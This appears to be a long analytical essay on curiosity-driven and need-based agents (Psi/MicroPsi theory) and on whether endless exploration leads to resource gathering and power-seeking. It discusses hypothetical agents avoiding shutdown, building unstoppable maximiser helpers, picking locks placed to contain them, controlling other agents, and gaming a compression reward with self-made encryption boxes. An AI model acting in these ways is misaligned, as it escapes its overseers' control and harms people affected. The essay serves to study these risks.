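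Prediction error is nearly the opposite of certainty, which falls when a prediction fails. Learning progress is the closest match, because the agent gets pleasure when its uncertainty falls. But in Bach's design, a correct prediction raises certainty even when the agent learns nothing from it. If a designer computed certainty from learning progress alone, the agent would lose interest in familiar things, so the case for unlimited exploration would no longer need to assume habituation separately.

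An agent can even lose certainty while gaining information. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that its pump works by suction, then sees a leak that leaves it equally unsure between suction and pressure. Its beliefs have changed, so it gains 0.74 bits of information. But its entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty (the average of −log₂ p over its hypotheses), rises from 0.47 bits to 1. The usual kind of curious agent would earn a reward for seeing the leak, while a Psi agent would lose certainty.

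### The noisy television

The first curious agents, around 1991, were rewarded directly for their prediction error. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it soon became clear that anything random could trap such an agent, and the first proposed remedy was to reward errors that shrink over time. The standard example of this trap is a television showing static.

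Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, nevertheless had considerable success with prediction error. They put agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with curiosity as their only reward. One version scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and another discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents also learnt to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

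None of these games trapped the agents, so Burda and colleagues built an environment that would. They began with a nine-room maze where the agent started in the room farthest from the goal and got a single point for reaching it. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but with it typically learnt to reach the goal every time. They then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learnt to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

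The trap works because an agent that understands the television still can't predict the next channel. If there are 32 equally likely channels, an agent that knows this still gives each one a probability of 1/32 and earns a reward of 5 bits each time it presses the button.

A Psi agent should soon look away from the television, so random noise can't keep it exploring forever. Every unexpected channel lowers its certainty. By Bach's formula for anticipation, it also has little to look forward to, because its skill at making sense of static will stay close to zero however long it watches. To keep exploring forever, the agent would need an endless supply of things it can work out.

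### The most an agent can expect to learn

Suppose the depot door follows one of eight rules, which the robot considers equally likely. The rules might depend on the hour, the weather or the weight on the doormat. A good test, such as trying the door at noon, eliminates half of the remaining rules. After three such tests, the robot knows the rule and has gained 3 bits of information. No series of tests could have provided more, because the robot started with only 3 bits of uncertainty.

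Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) supply the mathematics for the general case in *Planning to Be Surprised*. They show that the information an agent can expect to gain from an action equals the mutual information between its hypotheses and the coming observation, which is the same as the expected fall in its entropy. They also show that these expected gains add up over a series of actions. If H is the entropy of the agent's beliefs, it follows that

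expected total gain = H at the start − expected H at the end.

Entropy over a list of hypotheses can't be negative, so the expected total can't be greater than H at the start.

This limit is an average, and a particular agent can gain more. The robot that was 90 per cent sure of suction started with 0.47 bits of entropy. It gains 0.15 bits if it finds out for certain that it was right, and 3.3 bits if it finds out that it was wrong. The average is also calculated from the agent's own probabilities, so it is little guide to what an agent will gain if its list of possible explanations leaves out the true one.

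An infinite number of possibilities doesn't make the limit infinite. Suppose the robot has an endless list of possible rules for the door and gives the first a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Its entropy is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + … = 2 bits,

which is less than it had with eight equally likely rules.

Some lists do have infinite entropy. One example divides the rules into infinitely many groups, with total probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The rules within each group are equally likely. The first group contains 4 rules, the second 16, the third 256, and each later group contains the square of the number before. Picking out a rule takes 2 bits within the first group, 4 within the second and 8 within the third. Every group therefore adds 1 bit to the average (1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4, then 1/8 × 8), so the average is infinite.

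Even so, the robot can finish, because a finite number of bits is enough to identify whichever rule is true. If the true rule is in the third group, it takes 3 bits to identify the group and 8 to identify the rule, or 11 in all. The average is infinite only because the later groups, though unlikely, are so enormous. An agent therefore can't keep gaining information forever from a single fixed rule, as long as the rule is on a list that the agent can count through.

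### Laws that stay and facts that change

If the door's rule is instead picked at random every morning, with each of the eight rules equally likely, the robot can gain 3 bits a day, or 1,095 bits a year, from that door alone for as long as it runs.

Whether these bits count depends on what the robot is trying to learn. They count if it is trying to predict what will happen when it pushes the door this afternoon, because that depends on today's rule. If it is trying to learn the permanent laws of its world, today's rule is only noise once it knows that the door is assigned one of eight rules every morning.

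In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) design an ideal law-seeking agent whose only aim is to gather as much information as possible about an unknown world. It considers every world that a computer program could generate, including worlds that involve chance, and gives simpler programs more weight. They prove that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, doesn't treat noise as information, and avoids traps it could never leave. Under the usual weighting, invented by Ray Solomonoff, the list of programs has infinite entropy, but identifying the agent's actual world still takes a finite number of bits.

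An earlier type of agent seeks improbable observations instead of changes in its beliefs. *AIXIjs* (2017) compares the two types in a simulated grid, where a tile next to the starting square gives out random signals. Two agents that seek improbable observations stop exploring and watch the tile constantly, while the information-seeking agent is not drawn to it.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two types have the same goal when all their hypotheses are deterministic, meaning that they assume nothing happens by chance. Such an agent treats the static on a television as a very long sequence that was fixed from the beginning, so every new dot reveals a little more about which world it lives in. If that assumption is wrong and the static is random, the agent can keep gaining this kind of information from it endlessly.

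Psi agents are mostly concerned with changing facts, such as what will happen next, so the robot is uncertain every morning until it has tested the door. Weather, other robots and visitors with bags of toys also create new uncertainty, though less regularly. As long as the world keeps changing, the agent will keep having uncertainty it can clear up.

This supports the argument for endless activity but weakens the argument for endless expansion. A robot that gets fresh uncertainty from the door each morning doesn't need to cross the hill for more. Whether the door is enough depends on how much uncertainty it supplies per day relative to how fast the certainty tank leaks.

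### Running low before running out

Some fixed facts also offer an unlimited total amount of information, if the agent has to learn a quantity exactly instead of choosing from a list. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin whose unknown bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The total information an agent can expect to gain from flipping it grows with the logarithm of the number of flips, so it has no upper limit.

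The total information gained from flipping the coin grows very slowly, though. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the first flip provides about 0.28 bits, the first thousand flips together provide about 4.4, and the first million about 9.4. To gain one more bit, the agent has to quadruple its total number of flips.

An agent with a leaking tank needs information at a steady rate, so an infinite total may be of no use to it. Suppose that each bit of information restores 0.2 of certainty and the tank leaks 0.01 per step. The robot then needs 0.05 bits per step. If it flips the coin once per step, the coin provides this much for only about a dozen flips. After that, the robot has to find another source, even though it could still learn infinitely much from the coin.

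The supply of things to learn can also speed up. Sun and colleagues imagine an endless row of slot machines in which the hundredth machine has 100 possible outcomes, the thousandth has 1,000, and so on. The agent has no idea which outcomes a machine favours before the first pull, and it can expect to learn more from a machine with more outcomes. The expected gain from a machine with 1,024 outcomes is a little over 9 bits. If new machines become available fast enough, the expected value of exploring is infinite even for an agent that discounts the future. Sun and colleagues conclude that the value of curiosity makes sense only if the information in the world, or its rate of growth, is limited.

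An agent's senses can limit how much it learns per step. If it can distinguish only 1,024 observations, it gains at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits per step on average, however rich the world is. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, its future curiosity rewards then add up to at most 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200 bits on average. The limit rises if the agent gets better sensors.

An agent may also stop too early. Sun and colleagues tested this with two clusters of five states each, joined by a corridor of 50 states. Movement within the clusters was random, in ways the agent had to learn, and movement along the corridor was completely predictable. An agent that learnt from its immediate information gain got stuck in the first cluster because the corridor stopped being informative after a few attempts. An agent that planned ahead kept crossing the corridor to learn about both clusters, and it learnt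 much more over the 4,000 steps, especially early on.

A boring border therefore won't reliably contain an agent that can plan. The island robot might stay in its valley because the hill is dull, but a better planner would cross the hill to reach whatever is on the other side. Perfect planning isn't practical because the amount of computation multiplies with every step. With two actions and five possible observations, looking ten steps ahead means considering ten billion sequences. However, a fairly good approximation was enough to cross the corridor.

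### Learning by thinking

The entropy limit applies only to an ideal reasoner, one that immediately sees everything that follows from what it knows. Such a reasoner would have nothing left to learn about chess after reading the rules, because they determine the best move in every position. A real agent that knows the rules perfectly can still improve for years while remaining unsure of its opponent's best reply. Bach's certainty urge responds to the agent's actual ability to predict, so chess can trigger it even though the rules contain no uncertainty.

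Compression progress takes account of this. Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain that the shortest description an agent can find gets shorter as it uses more computing time. At first, it can only store n bits of data as they are. With unlimited time, it could find the shortest program that produces them, of length K. The total progress it can make on that data is therefore n − K, apart from a small constant. This supply is finite, like the eight rules of the door, but no general method can calculate K, so an agent that has found nothing for a week can't tell whether anything is left to find.

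The agent can still make a good guess. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. For example, if the chance halves with each unit of waiting, it is below one in a thousand after ten units. They found the same pattern in experiments with three very simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. An agent that goes by this chance will drop a subject some time after it stops making progress. If other subjects are available, it will move on to them, so a dead end is more likely to redirect its curiosity than to end it.

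A robot can also learn more about subjects it had exhausted. Herrmann and Schmidhuber judge a new object together with everything the agent has stored, and the most interesting case is one in which the object and the stored data each make the other easier to describe. If the robot has filled its memory with tide tables and then finds a chart of the moon, the chart may let it shorten the tables considerably, so it learns something new about tides without observing them again. The robot uses up 25 kinds of object every 1,000 steps, but one good discovery could make many exhausted kinds worth another look, and the robot could stay at home longer.

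### Language models that write their own lessons

An agent that can learn from its own thinking can produce its own material to learn from. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a loop in which a system, such as a large language model, learns from some data, uses what it has learnt to produce new text or problems, and then learns from those. But models that train repeatedly on whatever they generate get worse, which researchers call model collapse. The system therefore needs a way to pick out the material it can still learn from.

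One kind of reward is based on information gain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber cite 2025 work by Herrmann and others that measures this gain by how much a model's predictions about existing data change. The reward for any one text fades, because once the text has changed the predictions, it can change them little further. The system therefore keeps earning reward only as long as it can write texts that still change the predictions in a useful way.

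The OMNI framework uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the premise that the model has absorbed human ideas of what is new and worthwhile from its training text. Herrmann and Schmidhuber agree that this works in practice, but they object that a task that would teach a person something may teach a machine nothing. They also argue that language models have no special insight into what they could still learn. The model's ratings therefore don't necessarily track the learner's progress. Without information about what the learner has mastered, the model could keep recommending a task after the learner has nothing to gain from it.

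Finding good material in advance is hard for any method. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that information gain, learning progress and compression progress all measure what a system has learnt only after it has trained. They want a measure that predicts progress beforehand. A system with a reliable one would waste less effort on material that yields no progress and would also be much better at finding more to learn.

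### Puzzles made to order

Schmidhuber has long argued that compression progress explains much more than exploration. The New Atlantis (2009) reported on his talk about curiosity, art, science, music and humour at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He said that the important quantity is the change in the number of bits an observer needs. A robot in a dark room is bored because the darkness is already completely compressible. Music gives it more bits and more to discover in them. A good caricature captures a famous face in a few lines, and a scientific law does the same for many observations.

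Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was in the audience. By his own account in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a later talk, Schmidhuber had proposed compression progress as the one goal an advanced AI would need, since it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could satisfy this goal far better with a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

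Suppose the robot builds a box that writes a million zeros and encrypts them with a random 128-bit key. The result looks like a million random bits, and the robot can't store it in less space. Then the box reveals the key. The robot can now replace the whole stream with the key and a short instruction, perhaps 1,000 bits in total. That is 999,000 bits of compression progress, compared with 8,800 from the tide formula. The box then draws a new key, and the robot can repeat the process.

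The box has to choose the key in secret, because a robot that already knew the key could compress the stream at once and would make no progress when the box revealed it. A robot that can build boxes could easily build one that does this.

Yudkowsky was arguing that it is hard to foresee what would best satisfy a goal. Schmidhuber thought of science and art because people find them valuable, but an AI searching for the highest score would have no reason to limit itself to options people find sensible. It also follows that a capable agent can't run out of compression progress as long as it has storage and electricity, and more of either lets it make more progress.

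The other measures are harder to exploit in this way. The key contains only 128 bits of uncertainty, so the robot's information gain could never exceed 128 bits per box, however long the stream. An agent that seeks permanent laws, like the one Orseau and colleagues designed, would gain almost nothing once it understood how the box works, because each new key is noise.

A Psi agent can use the box too, but its reward can't keep growing because its certainty tank can't rise above full. Once the tank is full, a billion zeros are worth no more to the agent than a million. If each box restores as much certainty as a new kind of object, one box every 20 steps is enough to offset the leak.

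The robot can satisfy its competence urge in a similar way, by making locks and trying to guess their keys. A 20-bit key has 1,048,576 possible values. If the robot can try half of them in the time it allows itself, it has an even chance of success, which is the medium difficulty that suits it best. When practice or a faster processor doubles its speed, it can add one bit to the key to return to even odds. It can therefore always make itself a harder problem without leaving the shed.

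This undermines the inference that if an agent must keep finding new things, it must keep exploring the world. But the box works only if the robot treats each puzzle as new. If its interest fades as it did with the 25 kinds of object, and all encrypted streams count as one kind, boxes can offset the leak for only 40 steps. The robot would then have to invent another kind of puzzle or go out and look for one. A designer who wants the robot to stay at home would have to let it keep finding the same kind of puzzle satisfying, but that robot may also learn very little about anything else.

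## Whether continued exploration leads to gathering resources and control

A robot that satisfies its curiosity with puzzles it makes itself needs little more than a shed and some electricity, even if it never stops exploring. It would gather more resources only if something connected exploring with acquiring. One possible link is that exploring uses up resources. Another is that an agent with a modest goal may go to great lengths to be sure of achieving it. The need for competence may also be partly a need for control.

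### Exploration uses up resources

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses a robot that only plays chess to illustrate that resources are generally useful. Even this robot would want space, time, energy and matter, and it would have no built-in concern for anyone it hurt while getting them.

An agent that has to keep exploring new ground has a use for resources. The island robot that uses up 25 new kinds of object every 1,000 steps has to travel further and further to reach unexplored ground. After 100,000 steps the edge of its explored territory is ten times as far away as it was after 1,000, so each round trip uses ten times as much fuel, even though the robot explores no faster. It could save fuel by building depots. If it needs one depot for the territory it covers in 1,000 steps, it will have 100 depots after 100,000 steps.

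Collecting resources can in turn cause exploration. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an article on Omohundro's website, argues that agents will prefer to get resources early, so that they can use them for longer and competitors can't take them first. This gives agents a reason to go looking for more. Whether the loop grows depends on what the agent finds. If a robot uses 10 units of fuel on an average trip and finds 12, it has enough for the next trip, with 2 units left over. If it finds 8, it has to keep going home to refuel.

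A need with a target weakens this loop, because the robot's tank holds only 100 units. The robot has a reason to store fuel elsewhere only if it expects to need that fuel later. How much it stores then depends on how far ahead it plans and how much certainty it requires.

Learning could also make the robot value a store for its own sake. In Bach's design, an agent that reaches a goal strengthens the links to the steps that led there, working backwards through its memory. Reaching an intermediate goal can also bring a direct reward, because it is a sign of competence. A robot that has filled canisters before many successful trips may therefore come to fill them when it has no trip planned. Under Bach's rules, it would still need an active urge to do this, so a robot with full tanks would stop.

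### How sure is sure enough?

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions "most likely" to accomplish its goal. Such an agent always prefers even a slightly better chance of success, however small its goal. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives the example of an agent whose goal is only a limited number of paperclips and that might obsessively count the ones it has.

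Suppose the robot's goal is to have a full tank tomorrow morning. Success has a utility of 1, and the chance of failure is 1 per cent. The robot can add safeguards, such as a spare canister or a fence around the depot. Each one halves the remaining risk but subtracts 0.001 from the robot's utility.

| Safeguards | Chance of failure | Total cost | Chance of success minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0.99 |
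| 1 | 0.5% | 0.001 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.002 | 0.9955 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.003 | 0.99575 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.004 | 0.995375 |

An agent that maximises expected utility buys three safeguards and stops, because a fourth would cost more than the agent would gain from it. It buys 13 if safeguards cost a thousandth as much, and never stops buying them if they are free.

The agent weighs only the downsides it cares about. A fence that cuts the other robots off from the depot may harm them greatly, but that harm won't deter a robot that doesn't count their losses. How far a maximiser goes therefore depends less on the size of its goal than on what it treats as a downside.

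A regulator can buy more safeguards than a maximiser, depending on its target. If the target is at least a 98 per cent chance of success, it buys none, since it already has 99 per cent. If the target is 99.9 per cent, it buys four, one more than the maximiser. If the target is 100 per cent, it keeps buying them indefinitely, whatever they cost.

*Aspiration-based* designs are meant to avoid this kind of striving. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that aim to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. An agent that held strictly to a target of 98 per cent would even have a reason to accept a little more risk.

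### What a Psi agent does about the last 1 per cent

A Psi agent accounts for its chance of success by multiplying each urge by competence. If its fuel urge is 0.4 and its general competence is 0.5, raising its specific competence from 0.99 to 0.99875 raises the strength of the fuel motive from 0.596 to 0.5995. This increase could change which of two nearly equal motives the agent follows. However, the rule only ranks the agent's current motives. It doesn't reward the agent for improving its chances, so it provides no reason to build a fence.

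The competence urge does provide one. If the robot succeeds 99 times out of 100, its general competence, as a simple average, settles at about 0.99, so it never quite reaches the target of 1 in the later MicroPsi equations. With a weight of 1, the remaining urge is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. A fuel shortage of 2 per cent produces an urge four times as strong, so a busy robot will almost always have a more urgent need than adding safeguards.

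An idle robot might keep adding safeguards. Bach's rule sets no minimum strength for an urge to cause action, so an urge of 0.0001 is enough to drive the agent's behaviour when every other urge is zero. Three safeguards would reduce the urge to about 0.0000016, but no number would remove it. A Psi agent therefore behaves like a regulator while it is busy, but when it has time to spare it could behave like a maximiser that gives up nothing by adding safeguards. The designer can easily prevent this by having the agent ignore urges below a certain strength or by setting the target for competence slightly below 1.

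The robot could still build fences because it is good at it. Each finished fence is a success, and the robot needs to keep succeeding because its sense of competence drains over time. Solving chess problems would work just as well. Which it chooses depends on what it has learnt to associate with success, and fences have the advantage of also protecting its fuel.

### Whether the agent would turn itself into a maximiser

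A satisficer is an agent that accepts any outcome above some threshold. Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program may turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser does at least as well by the same measure and becoming one may be the simplest way to reach the threshold.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay gave this example. Sally, who is content with an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she can expect only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and could expect 9. She therefore has to become a maximiser to reach her threshold.

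Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that such an agent would be indifferent between changing and staying as it is, so the outcome depends on its rule for breaking ties. This claim is weaker than the essay's title suggests, but a designer who hasn't thought about that rule still can't rule out the agent changing.

For a Psi agent, the danger depends on what the new maximiser would maximise. If the agent keeps its needs and only pursues them more thoroughly, it will maximise how close its tanks stay to their targets. Its needs would not grow, so it would have no use for a billion units of fuel in a tank that holds 100. The danger in this case is that it would be too thorough, because it would care about every small risk of running short and adopt every safeguard that was worth the resources it required.

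The agent might also build a maximiser. Another commenter pointed out that a simple way to satisfy a limited goal is often to make a helper that gathers resources, and that the helper may carry on after its maker is satisfied. The island robot could build a digging machine to bring it fuel, without giving the machine a way to stop. The robot's tank would stay full and all its urges would be weak, so it might rest while the machine dug up the island. Someone who watched only the robot would see nothing wrong.

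### Competence as power over others

MicroPsi agents also need approval. Other agents satisfy this need by sending signals that amount to smiles, and frowns reduce that satisfaction. An agent that pleads for help implicitly promises approval or cooperation in return.

Bach counts social power as a form of competence, so power over others is useful to the agent even though power has no tank of its own. Suppose one robot gets smiles by helping its neighbours, and another gets them by controlling the only fuel depot. Both have a full company tank and a long record of success, so their competence is equally high and neither need favours the helpful robot.

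Other agents may encourage restraint, since they can signal disapproval of a robot that hoards fuel. But this works only if they are free to signal disapproval, and it doesn't protect creatures that can't send the signal. Bach also suggests an extension in which the agent sends itself signals of approval for following social norms it has internalised. This is the closest thing to a conscience in his design, and how much it would restrain the agent depends on which norms the agent has learnt.

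General competence also reflects the agent's ability to overcome obstacles, and Bach doesn't distinguish natural obstacles from those people put up deliberately. If someone locks a gate to keep the robot in its valley and the robot can pick the lock about half the time, the gate is the kind of medium-difficulty problem that suits the robot.

Control can help with certainty too. Other robots are among the least predictable things on the island, so a robot that locked them up could predict events more easily. But if familiar events satisfy it less and less, it has a reason to leave the others free, because they supply surprises it can learn from. A robot that is fully satisfied by familiar events has a reason to control the others but no reason to expand in search of novelty. Control and exploration, the two main ways the certainty urge could extend an agent's reach, therefore tend to work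 against each other, although an agent could still control one region and explore another.

### Measuring control

Researchers have a measure of control called empowerment. As Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, summarise a definition by Salge and others, it is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it will observe n steps later:

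empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S),

where A stands for the actions, S for the later observation and p(a) for the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. A television showing random static gives an agent no empowerment, because its actions don't affect what it sees.

If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach 8 places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it opens a gate to 8 more, it has 4 bits. The next bit requires 16 more places, and the one after that requires 32. To gain one bit every day, an agent would have to double its reach daily, and after 20 days it would need to reach about a million times as many places as at the start. A regulator with a target of 4 bits would stop once it had opened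 the gate.

Unlike empowerment, Bach's general competence measures how often an agent succeeds at what it tries. Suppose a robot lives in a locked shed with two corners, a fuel pipe and a supply of easy puzzles. It can reach only two places, so it has 1 bit of empowerment, but it succeeds at nearly everything it tries, so its competence is close to 1. A robot that roams the whole island and fails at half its tasks has far more empowerment but a competence of about 0.5.

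The roaming robot can raise its competence by acquiring better tools and more control, or by attempting easier things, which usually takes less effort. This is a good reason to expect modest behaviour from an agent whose competence is a running average with a ceiling, but not if the designer gives extra credit for difficult tasks or new skills. An agent that needed ever harder problems could find them in chess, though it might also find them in running an economy.

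### Theorems about power

Turner and colleagues offer a different measure, based on how well an agent could pursue many different goals. They imagine assigning rewards to the states of a small world at random, working out the best the agent could do from its present state, and averaging the result over many assignments. In symbols,

power(s) = (1 − d)/d × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the discounted reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now and d is the discount factor. The first factor keeps the total from growing just because the future is long.

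If each state's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards. With k such states, its power is k/(k + 1), so each extra state increases power, but adds less than the one before. Power is about 0.91 with ten states and 0.99 with a hundred.

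The main theorems concern what the best policy does under most reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose there are only three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can go to these outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in only two, so an agent that picks the best outcome stays alive in the other four. Similarly, Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of options contains a copy of another, the best policy favours the larger set at least as often as the smaller one across the possible shuffles of the rewards.

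Shutdown is usually a single state that an agent cannot leave, while an agent that stays on can still reach many states. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid shutdown. They only conjecture that such agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The proofs assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world it can observe completely. They also count every shuffled reward function equally, whereas designers choose reward functions on purpose. Even under these conditions, seeking power isn't always best. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a move that leads to a power of 3/4 is best for only a third of random reward functions, while one that leads to 2/3 is best for the rest.

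A Psi agent may well be an exception to the result about shutdown. Suppose the agent earns reward only by closing the gap between its tanks and their targets, loses an equal amount by widening it, and earns nothing further once it is off. If all its tanks are full, staying on can't increase its total reward, and leaks will reduce it. The agent therefore has no reason to resist being switched off. This changes if the designer scores shutdown as an empty tank or gives gains more weight than losses. The agent that could earn 0.09 every time it scrambled and solved a puzzle would lose an endless supply of reward if someone switched it off.

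### Agents that don't maximise

The assumption that the agent acts optimally is not essential. Turner and Tadepalli replace it with a condition they call retargetability. Roughly, an agent is retargetable from one set of outcomes to a larger one if, whenever a setting makes it prefer the smaller set, some permitted change to that setting makes it prefer the larger set instead. If every such setting has n distinct changes that do this, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one.

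Many kinds of agent meet this condition, including some that choose at random. It also provably covers any procedure that decides by the expected utility of outcomes, which can include a satisficer. One example is a Pac-Man player that picks at random between outcomes worth at least 5. In four of the six assignments, death is one of two acceptable outcomes, so the player dies half the time. In the other two, death is unacceptable, so the player always survives. Over all six assignments, this satisficer dies a third of the time, as often as the maximiser, but no single assignment makes it prefer death to survival.

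An agent isn't retargetable if it always does the same thing or explores too poorly to find the larger set. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past deadly traps to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli explain that DQN, an early learning program, never learnt to leave under the kind of reward they consider, so changing the values of items elsewhere can't affect what it does. A better explorer that can reach a sword in a later room will stay with the key in the first room when keys are worth more, and leave for the sword when swords are worth more.

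The same test applies to the island robot. If it can meet all its needs in the valley, the designer can swap the weights of fuel, company and certainty without giving it a reason to leave. If certainty requires new kinds of object and the valley has run out of them, any setting that puts enough weight on certainty will make the robot leave. A fixed set of needs that the agent can meet locally therefore restricts power-seeking, but habituation can remove that restriction.

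### From useful to dangerous

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows much about what agents will do. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. An argument for catastrophe has to show both that agents will pursue power and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

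This fits need-based agents in one respect, because they have several goals and none is supposed to override all the others. But concern for other people stops Thorstad from robbing the bank, and MicroPsi's basic needs include nothing quite like it. A robot that balances fuel, certainty, competence and approval may leave a bank alone because it is busy or because its neighbours would disapprove. It has no reason to do so for the sake of the people whose money is inside, unless learnt norms give it one.

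Thorstad also doubts that the misaligned goals of simple programs will reappear in capable ones. One program trained to open chests with keys ended up collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad argues that training on a much wider range of situations makes such mistakes less likely, and that language models already understand a good deal about morality. GPT-4o refused, and gave sensible moral reasons, when asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that the model can identify the right answer, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long task of its own.

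Opposition can restrain even an agent with no scruples. A commenter on Armstrong's essay noted that an agent that needs only a little may prefer to ask for it, since trying to take over the world would provoke resistance and might fail. For example, a robot that can trade for fuel would be foolish to start a war over it. This argument works well as long as the agent could plausibly lose.

### When the planner is strong

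An agent's knowledge limits how much power it can use. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent choosing between two rooms. The left room has two easily found exits, while the right room has one easily found exit and two that are almost impossible to find by chance. An agent that knows only the easy exits has more options in the left room, but once it discovers the hidden ones, it has more in the right room.

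The agent's power grows as it learns the exits, even though the building stays the same. With rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, an agent that acts at random can expect a reward of 1/2. If it knows the three easy exits, it can expect 3/4, and if it knows all five, 5/6. So exploration can increase an agent's control before the agent has acquired anything. A weak planner may stay in its valley because it sees no better option, but the same needs could lead a stronger planner to leave.

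Looking further ahead also makes larger projects worthwhile. Suppose that a project would permanently reduce the robot's average shortage by 0.01 per step. If the robot discounts each further step by a factor d, the project is worth about

0.01 / (1 − d).

With d at 0.95, the project is worth 0.2, so the robot would put up with a shortage of 0.1 for about two steps to complete it. With d at 0.999, the project is worth 10, and the robot would put up with the same shortage for about 100 steps. With d at 0.99999, the project is worth 1,000. The robot's needs haven't changed, and its urges may be just as weak as before, but it now has a reason to undertake a project thousands of times as large.

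A strong planner can also foresee more ways to run short. It may realise that the depot could close in ten years, that another robot could take its fuel or that its owners could switch it off (if that counts as a loss under its design). Each is a remaining risk of the kind in the safeguard example. Competing needs limit its response less than a weak agent's, because a capable robot finishes chores quickly and can delegate others. Each safeguard also takes less effort as the robot's skill increases, and for a maximiser every halving of that effort makes about one more safeguard worthwhile.

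Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that the idea may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's final goals, we often can't tell which of its options would give it more power. Tarsney finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Opposition would matter less to such an agent, and taking control could be the safest way to keep its tanks full for good, even if the tanks are small.

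## Whether agents and people keep to such targets in practice

The Psi agents that Dörner's group and others have run show what happens when a programmer has to give every need a number, some of which is hard to predict from the theory. But these agents were weak planners in small worlds, so they can't show what a strong planner with the same needs would do. People plan much better, and Psi theory is meant to describe them, so human behaviour is also evidence.

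### How far the steam engine explores

The full version of Dörner's island has 45 places, which differ in features such as trees, puddles and rocks. Ψ, the simulated steam engine, can move in eight compass directions, though some moves work only from certain places. It can also act on objects in five ways, such as shaking or hammering them. It gets fuel from sunflowers and hazelnuts, and water from puddles. In some places, falling rocks damage it.

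The run that Dörner and colleagues plot uses a simpler world, in which each situation is a string of six binary digits, so there are at most 64 situations. Ψ ends up moving back and forth between two of them. In their example, it reaches fuel in six moves and water in eleven. They then describe how it gets bored and explores again, but they don't report how many new situations it visits or whether that number falls over time.

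Even a count would be hard to interpret. If Ψ tried one new situation every 20 time steps, it would have seen all 64 situations after 1,280 steps. Its exploration would then level off whether or not its needs were satisfied, apart from return visits to places it had forgotten.

Ψ also explores without moving. When its certainty is low, it may consider what it would do if its usual source of water dried up, and search its memory for another. In one example it half remembers a second source, which does exist, and starts to plan a route. It rejects the first route because it ends somewhere painful. This kind of exploration uses nothing on the island, but it can only improve on what Ψ already remembers.

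Dörner and colleagues attribute Ψ's boredom to the small satisfactions of its routine. For this to be right, one large satisfaction has to count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Suppose instead that each drink raises competence in proportion to the water it restores, and that water falls by 0.01 per step. An agent that drinks every 10 steps restores 0.1 each time, and one that drinks every 50 steps restores 0.5. Over 100 steps, both restore 1.0 and gain the same competence.

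Another version of the theory predicts something different. In the Bamberg dissertation *Komplexitätsmanagement als Kompetenzmanagement* ("Managing complexity as managing competence"), Meck (2013) takes from Dörner's 1999 book the idea that an agent's general competence depends mostly on how much displeasure it has had, and less on its pleasures. A well-fed agent on a familiar route has hardly any displeasure, so its competence should stay high, and it should have no reason to get bored unless competence also declines on its own.

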